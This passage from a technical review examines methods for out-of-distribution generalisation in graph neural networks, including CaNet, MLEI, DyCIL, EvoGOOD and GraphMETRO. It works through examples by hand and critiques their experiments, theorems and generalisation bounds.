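The intervention formula ignores what the ego-graph reveals about the environment, which is an odd starting point for a method with node-specific environments. In practice, CaNet maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of P(Y | do(G)):

E_q [log P(Y | G, e)] − KL(q(e | G) ‖ p_0(e)).

Here q(e | G) is the estimated distribution over pseudo-environments for the node, p_0 is the uniform distribution over them, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p_0. The left term rewards weights that help predict the node's label, while the right term pushes every node's weights towards uniform, so CaNet compromises between using the clue in the ego-graph and ignoring it.

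The estimator has no side information, so the impossibility result for pooled data still applies. The guarantee therefore has to come from assumptions about the model. The equal prior also treats nodes as unrelated, even though two friends are more likely than two strangers to come from the same network.

### One CaNet layer, step by step

Each layer of CaNet is a mixture of experts, with K propagation branches as the experts and the environment estimator as the gate. For a node u with vector z_u, the layer works as follows:

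1. A learned matrix turns z_u into K scores, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities π_1, …, π_K that add up to one.
2. During training, the layer adds random noise to the logarithms of these probabilities and converts the results into weights e_1, …, e_K. A temperature setting controls how close the weights come to choosing a single pseudo-environment.
3. Each branch k combines the neighbours' vectors and the node's own vector, using its own matrices D_k and S_k.
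4. The layer adds up the branch outputs, multiplied by the weights, and applies an activation function σ.

The update is

new z_u = σ( Σ_k e_k · [ D_k · Σ_v z_v / √(d_u · d_v) + S_k · z_u ] ),

where v runs over the neighbours and d is a node's number of links. A second version, CaNet-GAT, replaces the fixed factor 1/√(d_u · d_v) with learned attention weights in each branch.

To work through an example by hand, let every vector be a single number. Node u has the value 1 and two neighbours with values 1 and 3. All three nodes have two links, so each neighbour's value is multiplied by 1/2, and together they contribute 2. With the noise set to zero and the temperature set to 1, the weights equal the probabilities.

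| Pseudo-environment | Score | Weight | D | S | Branch output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Branch 1 follows the neighbours, branch 2 reverses their sign and branch 3 does not use them. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the new value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, it would be −0.1, which ReLU, a common activation function, would change to 0.

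The training loss for a node with L layers is

−log(predicted probability of the true class) + (λ/L) · Σ_l Σ_k e_k · log(K · π_k),

where l runs over the layers. For the weights in the table, the inner sum is 0.6 · log 1.8 + 0.3 · log 0.9 + 0.1 · log 0.3 = 0.20. It would be 0 with equal weights and 1.10 with all the weight on one pseudo-environment. If the model has one layer, λ = 1 and the true class has a predicted probability of 0.80, equal weights would give a lower loss unless they reduced that probability below about 0.65.

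The calculation uses the standard form of the noise step, which adds noise to the logarithms of the probabilities. The equation printed in the paper adds noise to the probabilities themselves. That would give weights of 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, and a penalty of −0.09, which no longer measures a distance from equal weights.

In each layer, the estimator uses node representations from before that layer's message passing. In the first layer, z_u therefore contains only the node's own features, so the estimator cannot use the difference between a node and its neighbours, which Han and colleagues found necessary for recognising heterophilic nodes. Information about direct neighbours reaches the estimator in the second layer.

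### The evidence for CaNet

Wu, Nie and colleagues tested three kinds of shift. For the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, they generated extra features from each node's label and a domain number, then trained on domains 1 to 3 and tested on 4 to 6. The shift is over time in Arxiv and Elliptic, and between languages in Twitch.

With a standard graph convolutional network (GCN) as the base, accuracy on the shifted Citeseer data rose from 74.9 per cent with ERM to 94.6 with CaNet. On Arxiv papers from 2018 to 2020, it rose from 45.8 to 56.3 per cent, and no other method exceeded 46.3. The gains over ERM on Twitch were only 1.0 to 1.4 points. On Elliptic, CaNet's F1 score was on average 12 per cent above the next best method's.

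On Citeseer, accuracy on unshifted test data also rose, from 85.8 to 95.2 per cent, so better handling of the shift explains only part of the gain there. On Cora, CaNet's gain over ERM was 22 points with a GCN but 6 points with a graph attention network. The extra features are computed from the label, so they remain informative in the test domains, and high accuracy there does not prove that CaNet has learned to ignore them.

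One ablation replaces the estimator with a plain average over the branches. In the GCN version, this isolates the effect of the node-specific weights, which are all that make CaNet's layer more flexible than an ordinary one. The branch outputs are added before the activation function, so equal weights merge the branches into a single ordinary layer. In the example above, this layer would have D = 0 and S = 2/3 for every node. Removing the node-specific weights clearly lowered accuracy on Arxiv, as did using one set of weights for all layers or dropping the KL penalty.

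All of these tests shift whole domains, years or countries. They show that node-specific weights can help with shared shifts, but not that the weights adapt to shifts that differ between nodes. Lu and colleagues also observed unstable training on Cora when they tested CaNet and one other model, so the weights did not prevent it.

### Looking beyond the ego-graph

An ego-graph of two or three steps may be too small to reveal the environment. *Expand Horizon* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) compares a node to the trunk in a picture of a tree. The area right around the trunk may look the same in a desert as on grassland, so a wider view is needed to tell them apart.

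Adding layers would enlarge the ego-graph, but Zhang and Chen argue that this leads to over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes the nodes' vectors too similar to distinguish. For example, if two linked nodes have values of 0 and 1 and each takes the average of itself and its neighbour, both have 0.5 after one step. Zhang and Chen ran CaNet with two to five layers on Arxiv and Citeseer and found that accuracy on shifted data fell as layers were added. However, the experiment did not measure over-smoothing, and deeper networks can fail for other reasons.

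The multi-level environment inference model (MLEI) adds a transformer, a network in which every node can exchange information with every other node, whether or not they are linked. Comparing all pairs directly would take about 29 billion comparisons on Arxiv, so MLEI reorders the matrix multiplications to make the amount of computation grow in proportion to the number of nodes. The transformer gives each node a global vector, which a second estimator uses to compute global environment weights. Each graph layer then runs its branches twice, once with CaNet's local weights and once with the global weights, and averages the results.

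MLEI also makes a prediction directly from the global vector, but the environment weights do not affect it. The printed formula multiplies the same vector by each weight and adds up the results, which returns the original vector because the weights sum to one. The global weights can therefore affect predictions only through the graph layers.

The table shows the results Zhang and Chen report on shifted data with a GCN as the base. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for Twitch, which uses the same ranking metric as in GOOD. A dash means the method ran out of memory.

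| Data set | Shifted part | ERM | EERM | CaNet | MLEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | new domains | 74.3 | 83.0 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| Citeseer | new domains | 74.9 | 74.8 | 93.1 | 94.6 |
| Pubmed | new domains | 81.4 | – | 88.1 | 91.8 |
| Arxiv | 2014–2016 | 56.3 | – | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| Arxiv | 2016–2018 | 53.5 | – | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| Arxiv | 2018–2020 | 45.8 | – | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Twitch | Spanish | 66.1 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
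| Twitch | French | 52.6 | 51.9 | 53.6 | 53.8 |
| Twitch | English | 63.2 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.6 |

On most of these data, MLEI improved on CaNet by much less than CaNet improved on ERM. On the latest Arxiv papers, MLEI beat CaNet by 1.4 points, with standard deviations of about one point for both methods. On Elliptic, MLEI was ahead in all eight test periods, by up to 4.4 points.

Zhang and Chen tested the model on Arxiv and Twitch with parts removed and found that each part contributed, more so for later Arxiv papers. But removing the global part removes both the transformer and the global environment weights, so the gain from that part may come from the additional information about distant nodes rather than from the weights. They also varied K, which is a more specific test of inferring environments because K = 1 gives every node the same environment, leaving nothing to infer. The best value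 was 3 in most cases.

### Environments for whole graphs

For molecules, each graph needs its own environment. DrugOOD, a benchmark for drug discovery, provides environment labels, but one of its data sets has 6,881 of them, one for each molecular scaffold. Piao, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Graphs via Hierarchical Semantic Environments*, argue that so many narrow environments hide the similarities between scaffolds, while dividing the molecules directly into two environments is too crude. Their method starts with as many inferred environments as there are labels and reduces the number in stages, for example from 6,881 to 3,440 to 2.

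At each stage, the method separates a molecule into an invariant and a variant subgraph. Each environment has its own classifier, which predicts the label from the variant subgraph. The probability that the molecule belongs to an environment is proportional to exp(−loss) for that environment's classifier. With two environments and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the probabilities are 69 and 31 per cent. Further terms make variant subgraphs similar within an environment and invariant subgraphs similar within a class. The method then uses the final environments to compute an IRM penalty.

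Piao and colleagues kept the invariant learning and changed only the source of the environments. The scores are ranking scores, as for Twitch.

| Environments | Scaffold shift | Size shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two, assigned at random | 68.54 | 67.63 |
| Provided by the data set | 68.77 | 67.60 |
| Two, inferred directly | 69.14 | 67.55 |
| As many as provided, inferred directly | 69.08 | 67.74 |
| Two, inferred in stages | 70.72 | 68.64 |

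Random environments contain no information, yet did about as well as the provided environments and those inferred directly. The differences on the scaffold shift are smaller than the standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8. On the size shift, even random environments beat ERM, which scored 66.70, so some of the improvement must come from other parts of the model. Only inferring environments in stages made a clear difference, but this also trains the subgraph extractor at several levels, which may itself help.

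### Continuous environments in dynamic graphs

A dynamic graph is a series of snapshots, such as a co-authorship network recorded every year. Its environments may change gradually. In *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give the example of researchers who slowly move between fields, a shift that a short list of separate environments describes poorly. Their model, DyCIL, infers a continuous distribution of environments and samples from it.

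DyCIL scores every edge using the nodes' features, the number of links each node has and the time. The highest-scoring edges, between 10 and 40 per cent depending on the data set, form the causal subgraph, and the rest form the variant subgraph. An attention network computes each node's vector from its causal neighbours in current and past snapshots. Another network takes the variant subgraph and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over environment vectors.

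The model then draws ten environment vectors for every snapshot. Each vector produces a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the prediction from the causal subgraph. For example, if that prediction is a score of 2 for a link that exists, factors of 0.5 and 0.9 reduce it to 1.0 and 1.8, giving losses of 0.31 and 0.15. DyCIL's training objective adds a penalty on the variance of these losses across environment vectors to the ordinary loss of the causal prediction.

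DyCIL can sample as many environments as training requires, including ones that lie between those observed. CaNet already has some of this flexibility, because its weights allow any mixture of its K branches. However, CaNet needs a node's weights to make a prediction, whereas DyCIL uses sampled environments only in training. DyCIL predicts from the causal subgraph alone, so it does not adapt to a node's environment at test time.

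DyCIL's printed loss has no term that keeps the samples diverse, so a normal distribution with almost no spread would also make the variance of the losses nearly zero. EERM prevents this by training its generators to increase that variance.

In one test, the models predicted future co-authorships in data mining, a field absent from training. DyCIL scored 86.5, compared with 76.6 for a standard dynamic network and 85.3 for the best alternative. On records of students' actions in online courses, it came second with 85.7, behind the top score of 86.0. In predicting a paper's venue on Aminer, a citation network, it beat the best alternative by about 1.2 to 1.5 points in each of three test years.

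The best evidence for sampling comes from co-author data with an artificial spurious feature. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues strengthened the spurious correlation in training from 0.6 to 0.8, DIDA and SILD, which take their interventions from observed data, lost 10.3 and 6.7 points. DyCIL lost 4.4 points, and EAGLE, an earlier method that also samples from an inferred distribution, lost 4.9. Removing DyCIL's environment generator lowered its scores on every data set, and more on real networks than on artificial ones. But this ablation does not replace the continuous distribution with a fixed list, so it does not show how much continuity contributes.

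A distribution fitted to past snapshots may not cover future environments. *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore models how environments change over time. Its method, EvoGOOD, splits the environment into a static part, which should stay the same if the snapshots are shuffled, and a dynamic part, which a recurrent network predicts from its earlier values. EvoGOOD can then generate samples for the next few steps. For each node, it replaces the changeable dimensions of the node's vector with observed or generated values, and penalises the variance of the resulting losses. This prepares the model for a continuing trend, but not for a sudden break such as the closure of a dark market in the Elliptic data, after which both ERM and EERM did worse.

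### What the inferred environments correspond to

Wu, Nie and colleagues do not require CaNet's pseudo-environments to match real contexts, and they report that known labels may not be informative enough to guide training. They plot the weight matrices of three branches to show that the branches learn different patterns. The matrices clearly differ, but matrices that start from different random values would differ anyway, and the plots do not show which nodes use which branch. A node may also favour one pseudo-environment in the first layer and another in the second, so it has no single inferred environment to compare with its country or year.

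One could still measure how well the weights predict each node's domain number, which is known in the tests on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Neither the CaNet paper nor Zhang and Chen report this. For dynamic graphs, *Environment-Aware Dynamic Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), which introduced EAGLE, argues that no environment labels with a practical meaning are available. This is a fair point about real networks but not about artificial ones. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues built a data set in which a house motif determines the labels and every training snapshot also contains one of three decoy motifs. They checked that DyCIL's causal subgraph included more of the houses as training went on, but did not report whether its environment vectors distinguished the decoys.

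Piao and colleagues came closest to checking inferred environments against known labels. They compared the scaffolds in their two inferred environments using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The scaffolds differed far more than they would by chance, and inferring the environments in stages produced a larger difference than inferring them directly. The inferred environments are therefore related to scaffolds, but scaffolds have no natural order, so the size of the gap depends on how they are numbered. Even a close match would not prove that the environments are useful, since the true scaffold labels worked no better than random ones in the same study.

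## Splitting each instance's shift into known components

GraphMETRO starts from a list of named changes and estimates which of them have affected each instance, whereas CaNet infers unnamed environments. Wu and colleagues, who presented GraphMETRO at NeurIPS 2024, can train it without environment labels because they create the shifts themselves and therefore know which changes affected each training example.

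### The assumption

The shift components are K kinds of random transformation, τ_1, …, τ_K. Wu and colleagues assume that any test graph differs from the training distribution by at most k of them, where k is smaller than K. The details of each transformation are random. For example, one version of edge removal deletes edges with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The published code contains 11 transformations, and most of the experiments use the five listed in the second section.

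Training keeps a graph's label when it transforms the graph, so listing a transformation also assumes that whatever it alters is irrelevant to the label. This assumption is how GraphMETRO gets around the impossibility result for pooled data. With digit pictures, the model would learn to ignore colour if the listed transformations changed colours, or shape if they distorted shapes. The designer has to use their own knowledge to choose which transformations to list.

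### From a graph to a prediction

The gate is a GNN that takes the graph and outputs K + 1 scores, one for each expert. Expert 0, the reference model, is for unshifted graphs, and each of the others is for one component. Every expert ξ_i turns the graph into a vector, and the model averages these vectors:

h(G) = Σ_i w_i(G) · ξ_i(G), where w(G) is the softmax of the gate's scores.

A classifier μ then predicts the label from h(G). For node-level tasks, G is a subgraph around the node.

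An average of vectors is only useful if the experts represent graphs in the same way. If one expert used positive numbers for course pages and another used negative ones, averaging would cancel the information. Wu and colleagues therefore require each expert to be referentially invariant to its own component, which means that

ξ_i(τ_i(G)) ≈ ξ_0(G)

for every graph G that the training distribution can produce. Given a graph with missing edges, the expert for dropped edges should return roughly the vector that the reference model gives for the intact graph. Ordinary invariance would only require an expert's output to stay the same before and after the change. Here all experts must also match the same reference.

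Suppose the components are size, degree (the number of edges per node) and feature noise, and a graph has both shrunk and become noisy. For simplicity, let each expert output a single number. The reference model outputs 10 for the intact graph, the shrinkage lowers this by 4, and the noise lowers it by another 2. Suppose the size and noise experts each exactly undo the effect of their own component, and the degree expert changes nothing.

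| Expert | Gate score | Estimated chance that the component is present | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 4 |
| Size | 3 | 0.95 | 0.726 | 8 |
| Degree | −3 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 4 |
| Noise | 2 | 0.88 | 0.267 | 6 |

The weighted average is 7.4, much closer to 10 than the uncorrected 4. But no choice of weights could produce 10, because an average cannot exceed its largest input, and every expert's output is below 10 since each corrects only one of the two shifts. To reach 10, the experts must learn to correct more than their own component when two shifts occur together.

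The weights also exaggerate the difference in the gate's confidence. Its confidence is almost as high for the noise as for the size, yet the size expert gets 2.7 times the weight of the noise expert.

### The two losses

At each training step, the method takes a graph G with label y, draws a combination τ of up to k transformations and applies it to G. The gate learns from the first loss,

L_1 = BCE(scores for τ(G), Y(τ)),

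where Y(τ) has a 1 for every component in τ and a 0 for the rest. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which treats each score as a separate yes-or-no prediction. In the example, Y(τ) is (0, 1, 0, 1), and the four predictions have losses of 0.13, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13. These targets record only whether a transformation occurred, so nothing in them teaches the gate how strong it was.

The experts and the classifier learn from the second loss,

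L_2 = CE(μ(h(τ(G))), y) + λ · d(h(τ(G)), ξ_0(G)).

The left term is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The right term, the alignment penalty, is the distance between the combined vector for the shifted graph and the reference vector for the original, divided by the number of entries. It is 2.6 in the example. Wu and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout. Giving every graph the same vector could reduce the alignment penalty to zero, but the classification loss would then be high.

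L_2 depends on the gate's weights, so it would normally train the gate too. Wu and colleagues block this to avoid interference between the two losses. In the example, moving all the weight to the size expert would raise the output from 7.4 to 8 and so reduce the alignment penalty. If the gate learned to do this, its scores would no longer indicate that the graph is noisy.

The block prevents the gate from learning which expert gives the best prediction, so in the example the gate keeps the worse weights. *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles* (2025) describes a later method, Moscat, that also trains the gate separately from the experts but is designed to capture how well each expert generalises.

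GraphMETRO also needs a lot of compute. Each prediction runs all K + 1 experts, and the transformations multiply the training data by about the same factor, so training time grows roughly with K².

### Two theorems about invariance

Wu and colleagues claim in Theorem 1 that a single component does not change the combined vector, so h(τ_i(G)) = h(G). In the proof, they write h(τ_i(G)) as a weighted sum over the experts and then drop every term except expert i's, arguing that the gate has identified τ_i. That step is valid only if expert i has all the weight, but a softmax always leaves some weight on the others.

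The next step contains an error. It replaces expert i's weight on the shifted graph with its weight on the original graph, which a perfect gate would set to zero. The conclusion still holds approximately for a perfect gate, for a simpler reason. On the shifted graph all the weight goes to expert i, whose output is close to ξ_0(G), and on the original graph all the weight goes to the reference model, whose output is ξ_0(G). For an imperfect gate, the triangle inequality gives

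‖h(τ_i(G)) − ξ_0(G)‖ ≤ Σ_j w_j · ‖ξ_j(τ_i(G)) − ξ_0(G)‖.

If the right expert is exact and has a weight of 0.9, and the others are off by at most 5, the combined vector is off by at most 0.5.

Theorem 2 extends the claim to combinations of components by removing one transformation at a time, which means applying Theorem 1 to graphs that have already undergone other transformations. But referential invariance covers only graphs from the training distribution, so the noise expert may fail on a noisy graph that has also shrunk. In the example, the size and noise experts both satisfy the definition, yet giving all the weight to either one produces 8 or 6 instead of 10.

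Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this step is approximate and point out that L_2 trains the model on combinations directly. The theorem therefore depends on how well that training works and gives no independent reason to expect the model to succeed on combinations larger than those in training.

An experiment with images suggests that larger combinations are hard. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on clean pictures and on pictures with one of six corruptions, including blur, noise and rotation, then tested them on 160 combinations of two to six corruptions. One of their models has a module for each corruption, which learns to turn the internal representation of a corrupted picture into that of the clean one. A GraphMETRO expert does something similar, but these modules run one after another, so their corrections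 can add up.

On three data sets, the modular model had a higher average accuracy than ERM in every comparison. It also beat a model with an extra loss for invariance in all but one comparison. The invariance loss improved only slightly on ERM. Accuracy fell as more corruptions were combined, and ERM and the invariance loss rarely did better than guessing on five or six corruptions.

These results support separate modules, but with two reservations. The modular model must be given the corruptions that are present, whereas GraphMETRO uses its gate to identify them. Mason and colleagues also ran three random seeds and reported the most instructive one. With another seed, the modular model did substantially worse on photographs of faces. GraphMETRO has the advantage of training on pairs of shifts as well as single ones.

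### The generalisation bound

Theorem 3 bounds the expected prediction loss on the test distribution from above by the average loss on transformed training graphs plus a small constant ε for sampling error. The proof assumes that the average loss over the test transformations cannot exceed the average loss over the training transformations, because training covers a wider range.

The test loss can exceed the average training loss when the mix of transformations changes. Suppose two transformations are equally common in training, and the model's loss is 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The average training loss is 0.5, but if every test graph has undergone the second transformation, the test loss is 1. More data would not close this gap, so ε does not account for it.

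A valid bound has to take into account how much more common a transformation can be in the test data than in training. Let L(τ) be the average loss on graphs that have undergone the combination τ, and let B be the largest value of P_test(τ)/P_train(τ). Since losses are never negative,

Σ_τ P_test(τ) · L(τ) ≤ B · Σ_τ P_train(τ) · L(τ).

The test loss is therefore at most B times the training loss, apart from sampling error. In the example, B is 2 and the bound is exactly 1. If the 16 types of shift from the second section are equally common in training, a test set containing only one type has B = 16. A training loss of 0.05 then guarantees only that the test loss is at most 0.8. If the test data contain a transformation that never occurred in training, or a familiar one at a strength outside the training range, B is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

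This bound can also cover shifts that depend on the instance, for example if student pages tend to lose links while course pages gain them. B is then the largest value of P_test(τ | G, y)/P_train(τ | G, y) over all graphs, labels and combinations.

Neither version of the bound includes the gate or the experts. The bound applies equally to a single network trained on transformed graphs, so only experiments can show whether the mixture helps.

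### Training for the worst transformation

The factor B appears because training controls only the average over transformations. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* instead studies how to minimise the largest error over a set of transformations T,

max over T of err(f, T(D)),

where T(D) is the training distribution after every input has undergone T. If some available model makes no errors under any transformation, ERM on all the transformed copies is enough. Otherwise ERM may sacrifice one transformation for the sake of the others, as in the example with losses of 0 and 1.

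The paper's algorithm first weights all the transformations equally and trains a model on data transformed in those proportions. It then increases the weights of the transformations on which the model does badly, and repeats. The final predictor picks one of the resulting models at random for each input. With enough data and 8 · ln(m)/ε² rounds for m transformations, its worst error is within ε of the best achievable. For 16 types of shift and ε = 0.1, this means training about 2,200 models. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of m.

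A low worst-case error also means a low error on any random mixture of the transformations, so no factor B is needed, but only if the choice of transformation does not depend on the instance. Otherwise the error can be higher than the worst case for any single transformation. Suppose a model misclassifies 10 per cent of pages under one transformation and a different 10 per cent under another. If each of these pages undergoes the transformation under which it is misclassified, the error is 20 per cent.

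An example in the paper shows that minimising the worst error can also lead to a bad choice. The figures are error rates in per cent, and the last column gives the average.

| Model | Transformation 1 | Transformation 2 | Transformation 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 49 | 17 |
| B | 1 | 49 | 49 | 33 |
| C | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

All three models have the same worst error, so the worst-case rule may select C, although A is clearly better. A has the lowest average error, which is closer to what GraphMETRO minimises. The paper proposes either maximising the number of transformations with a low error or subtracting from each error the lowest one achievable under that transformation. Its only experiment uses artificial Boolean functions, so it does not show how these rules would perform on graphs.

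### Results on real data

Wu and colleagues tested GraphMETRO on four data sets from the GOOD collection, all with covariate shifts. The table gives means and standard deviations on the shifted test data. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for Twitch, which uses a different measure where 50 is equivalent to guessing.

| Data set | ERM | Best alternative | GraphMETRO | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
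| WebKB | 14.29 ± 3.24 | EERM, 24.61 ± 4.86 | 41.11 ± 7.47 | < 0.001 |
| Twitch | 48.95 ± 3.19 | EERM, 51.34 ± 1.41 | 53.50 ± 2.42 | 0.023 |
| Twitter | 56.44 ± 0.45 | group DRO, 56.65 ± 1.72 | 57.24 ± 2.56 | 0.042 |
| SST2 | 80.52 ± 1.13 | group DRO, 81.67 ± 0.45 | 81.87 ± 0.22 | 0.081 |

GraphMETRO had the highest mean on all four datasets. Its abstract reports gains of 67 per cent on WebKB and 4.2 per cent on Twitch. These percentages are relative to EERM's scores, and the gains are 16.5 points on WebKB and 2.2 on Twitch.

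The reported p-values look too low for these means and standard deviations. If each method was run five times, Welch's two-sample t-test gives p-values of about 0.005 for WebKB, 0.13 for Twitch, 0.7 for Twitter and 0.4 for SST2, so only the gain on WebKB is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

GraphMETRO correctly classified an average of about 52 of WebKB's 126 shifted pages, compared with about 31 for EERM and 18 for ERM. GraphMETRO's standard deviation was about nine pages. Its lead is too large to be explained by random variation between runs, but it comes from a single split of one small graph, so reruns by other teams and results on larger data sets matter more.

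It is also unclear which part of the method produced the gains. In these experiments, GraphMETRO has a separate GNN for every expert, so it has several times as many weights as the ERM model. It also trains on transformed graphs. The comparison on real data has no baseline that trains one network on the same transformed graphs, so the effect of the mixture can't be separated from that of the extra training data. Wu and colleagues also chose a learning rate for GraphMETRO that was ten times the rate for ERM on the two node-level datasets.

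### Results on artificial shifts

The missing comparison exists for artificial shifts. Wu and colleagues transformed the test parts of two citation networks (DBLP and CiteSeer) and two collections of social graphs (IMDB-MULTI and REDDIT-BINARY), creating one test set per dataset for each of the 14 types of shift mentioned in the second section. "ERM with transformations" is a single network trained on data transformed in the same ways as the test sets. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 14 test sets. Only the averages are safe to use, because the labels of the individual tests in the paper's tables do not match its text.

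| Data set | ERM | ERM with transformations | GraphMETRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 77.88 | 78.63 | 81.08 |
| CiteSeer | 72.29 | 72.41 | 76.36 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 44.31 | 45.58 | 47.82 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 63.71 | 67.56 | 68.51 |

GraphMETRO beat the single network trained on transformed data by 1.0 to 4.0 points, which is better evidence for the mixture than the results on real data. Some of this advantage may still come from GraphMETRO's size. Wu and colleagues themselves suggest that a more expressive model could explain why it sometimes did better on unshifted data too.

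In each test set, every graph undergoes the same kind of transformation. This matters little for separate graphs. The prediction for one graph does not depend on the others, so the average accuracy over the 14 test sets equals the accuracy on one large set in which the kind of shift varies from graph to graph. This doesn't hold for the linked nodes of a citation network, and these tests do not include neighbours with different shifts.

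### Which parts matter

Wu and colleagues also tested versions of the model with parts removed or changed, and scored them in the same units as the main results on real data.

| Version | WebKB | Twitch | Twitter | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 41.11 | 53.50 | 57.24 | 81.87 |
| No alignment (λ = 0) | 18.79 | 50.88 | 56.97 | 81.15 |
| No gate loss (L_1) | 23.22 | 50.58 | 56.14 | 78.98 |
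| Shared encoder | 31.14 | 52.69 | 57.15 | 81.68 |

Removing the alignment penalty more than halved accuracy on WebKB. Wu and colleagues conclude that without it, the experts learn incompatible representations, which the classifier cannot use once they are averaged. But the penalty also trains the model to give a shifted graph the same vector as the original. The test removes both functions, so it does not show which matters more.

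Without the gate loss, the model did worse than ERM on Twitter and SST2. If the second loss still could not reach the gate in this version, the gate received no training. The result would then show that a trained gate is better than an arbitrary one, but not that recognising transformations is the best thing for a gate to learn. The comparison omits the obvious alternative, a gate trained on the prediction loss.

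In the version with a shared encoder, all experts use the same GNN, followed by a small network for each expert. This saves memory but lowers the score by 10 points on WebKB and by less than one point on each of the other data sets. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to the limited capacity of the small networks, so model size may explain part of the full model's gain.

Adding more transformations usually made the model less accurate. On WebKB, accuracy fell from 42.4 to 31.9 per cent as the list grew from two towards seven. The paper offers two explanations. Some transformations are unrelated to the real shift, and the gate is worse at distinguishing between transformations when the list is longer. The corrected bound suggests a third explanation. If at most two components act at once, two components give four types of shift and seven give 29. If all types are equally common in training,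 each type's share shrinks as the list grows, and B rises from 4 to 29 for a test set that contains only one type.

A short list of transformations may miss the real shift, but adding more weakens the training for each one. Wu and colleagues always added the transformations in the same order, so the decline could also be due to the particular ones they added last.

### What the gate recognises

The gates identified shift components with an accuracy of 92.4 per cent on WebKB and 93.8 per cent on Twitch. These figures seem to be the share of separate yes-or-no decisions that were correct. Each instance requires six decisions, one for each of the five components and one for the reference. If all 16 types were equally common, a gate that always output "no" would be right about 73 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, a gate with 92.4 per cent accuracy would get all six decisions right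 for about 62 per cent of instances.

Wu and colleagues could measure this only on shifts they had created. For the real test data, they averaged the gate's output. The average was highest for added edges on WebKB, and for changed features and missing nodes on Twitch. They consider this plausible for a move between universities or languages but acknowledge that it is hard to verify. One could partly check the WebKB result by counting links to see whether pages at the new university have more of them. Even if they do, a gate with a fixed list of shifts must assign every unfamiliar graph to shifts on that list, including graphs whose actual shift is not on it.

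The averages also do not show the variation between instances that GraphMETRO is supposed to capture. If nearly all WebKB pages had the same gate weights, one fixed set of weights would work just as well. The paper does not report how much the weights vary within a test set.

There is better evidence that the experts specialise. On the Twitter dataset, Wu and colleagues measured the distance between each expert's output for graphs with each shift component and the reference model's output for the intact graphs. The distances were small when the expert matched the component.

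### When a transformation changes the label

A serious objection to the method is that a transformation may change the correct label. Sun and colleagues raise this against GraphMETRO, citing the Motif data, where a small motif determines the label. A house motif has six edges. If each edge disappears with probability between 0.3 and 0.5, the whole house survives only 2 to 12 per cent of the time. Removing the edge between the walls and the roof leaves a ring of five nodes, which resembles another class in the data. GraphMETRO would still train the classifier to label the ring a house, and the alignment penalty would pull the ring's vector towards the vector for a house.

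Luo, McThrow and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Data Augmentations for Graph Classification*, measured how dropping nodes affects accuracy on graphs whose label is the number of triangles they contain. In one of their examples, removing two nodes reduces the number of triangles from four to one, but the training label stays at four. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent without any transformations, 47.3 per cent when nodes were dropped at random, and 52.2 per cent when only nodes outside the triangles were dropped. Dropping nodes can therefore help or harm accuracy, depending on whether it preserves the label.

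Their results on real data varied greatly with the type of graph. Randomly removing and adding edges cut accuracy from 80.4 to 54.5 per cent on NCI1, a set of molecules, but on COLLAB, a set of social networks, accuracy rose slightly, from 80.6 to 81.6 per cent. But on another set of molecules, used for predicting HIV inhibition, the ranking score barely changed (75.6 against 75.5).

Other work on graph learning makes the same distinction. *Data-Driven Self-Supervised Graph Representation Learning* (2024) regards random dropping as acceptable for social graphs but warns that losing one atom or bond can alter a molecule's essential properties. *Structural Hierarchy and Geometry in Molecular Representation Learning* (2026) found that molecular graphs break into more fragments as random bond removal rises from 5 to 30 per cent, whereas masking features leaves them connected. *GATTA* (2026) raises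 a similar concern for node-level tasks, because even a small change to a node's links or features can alter the evidence that a GNN has for its label, while rotating or cropping a picture usually leaves that evidence intact.

Wu and colleagues left GOOD's molecular data out of their experiments because choosing suitable components would require expert knowledge. They also excluded its data sets with synthetic shifts, such as Motif. Their results therefore don't cover the graphs for which the objection is strongest.

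A defender of GraphMETRO can reply that whether a transformed graph should keep its label depends on what the transformation represents. If a web crawler misses half the links on a course page, the page is still a course page, so keeping the label is correct. The same is true if a database record omits one of a molecule's bonds. The objection applies when the altered graph represents a different object, such as a molecule that really lacks the bond. The same transformation may represent either case, and the graph alone is not enough to tell which.

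One remedy is to design transformations for each field. Wu and colleagues suggest adding carbon structures to a molecule while preserving its functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how it reacts. They also suggest using a sample of unlabelled test data to choose the transformations that bring the training data closest to that sample.

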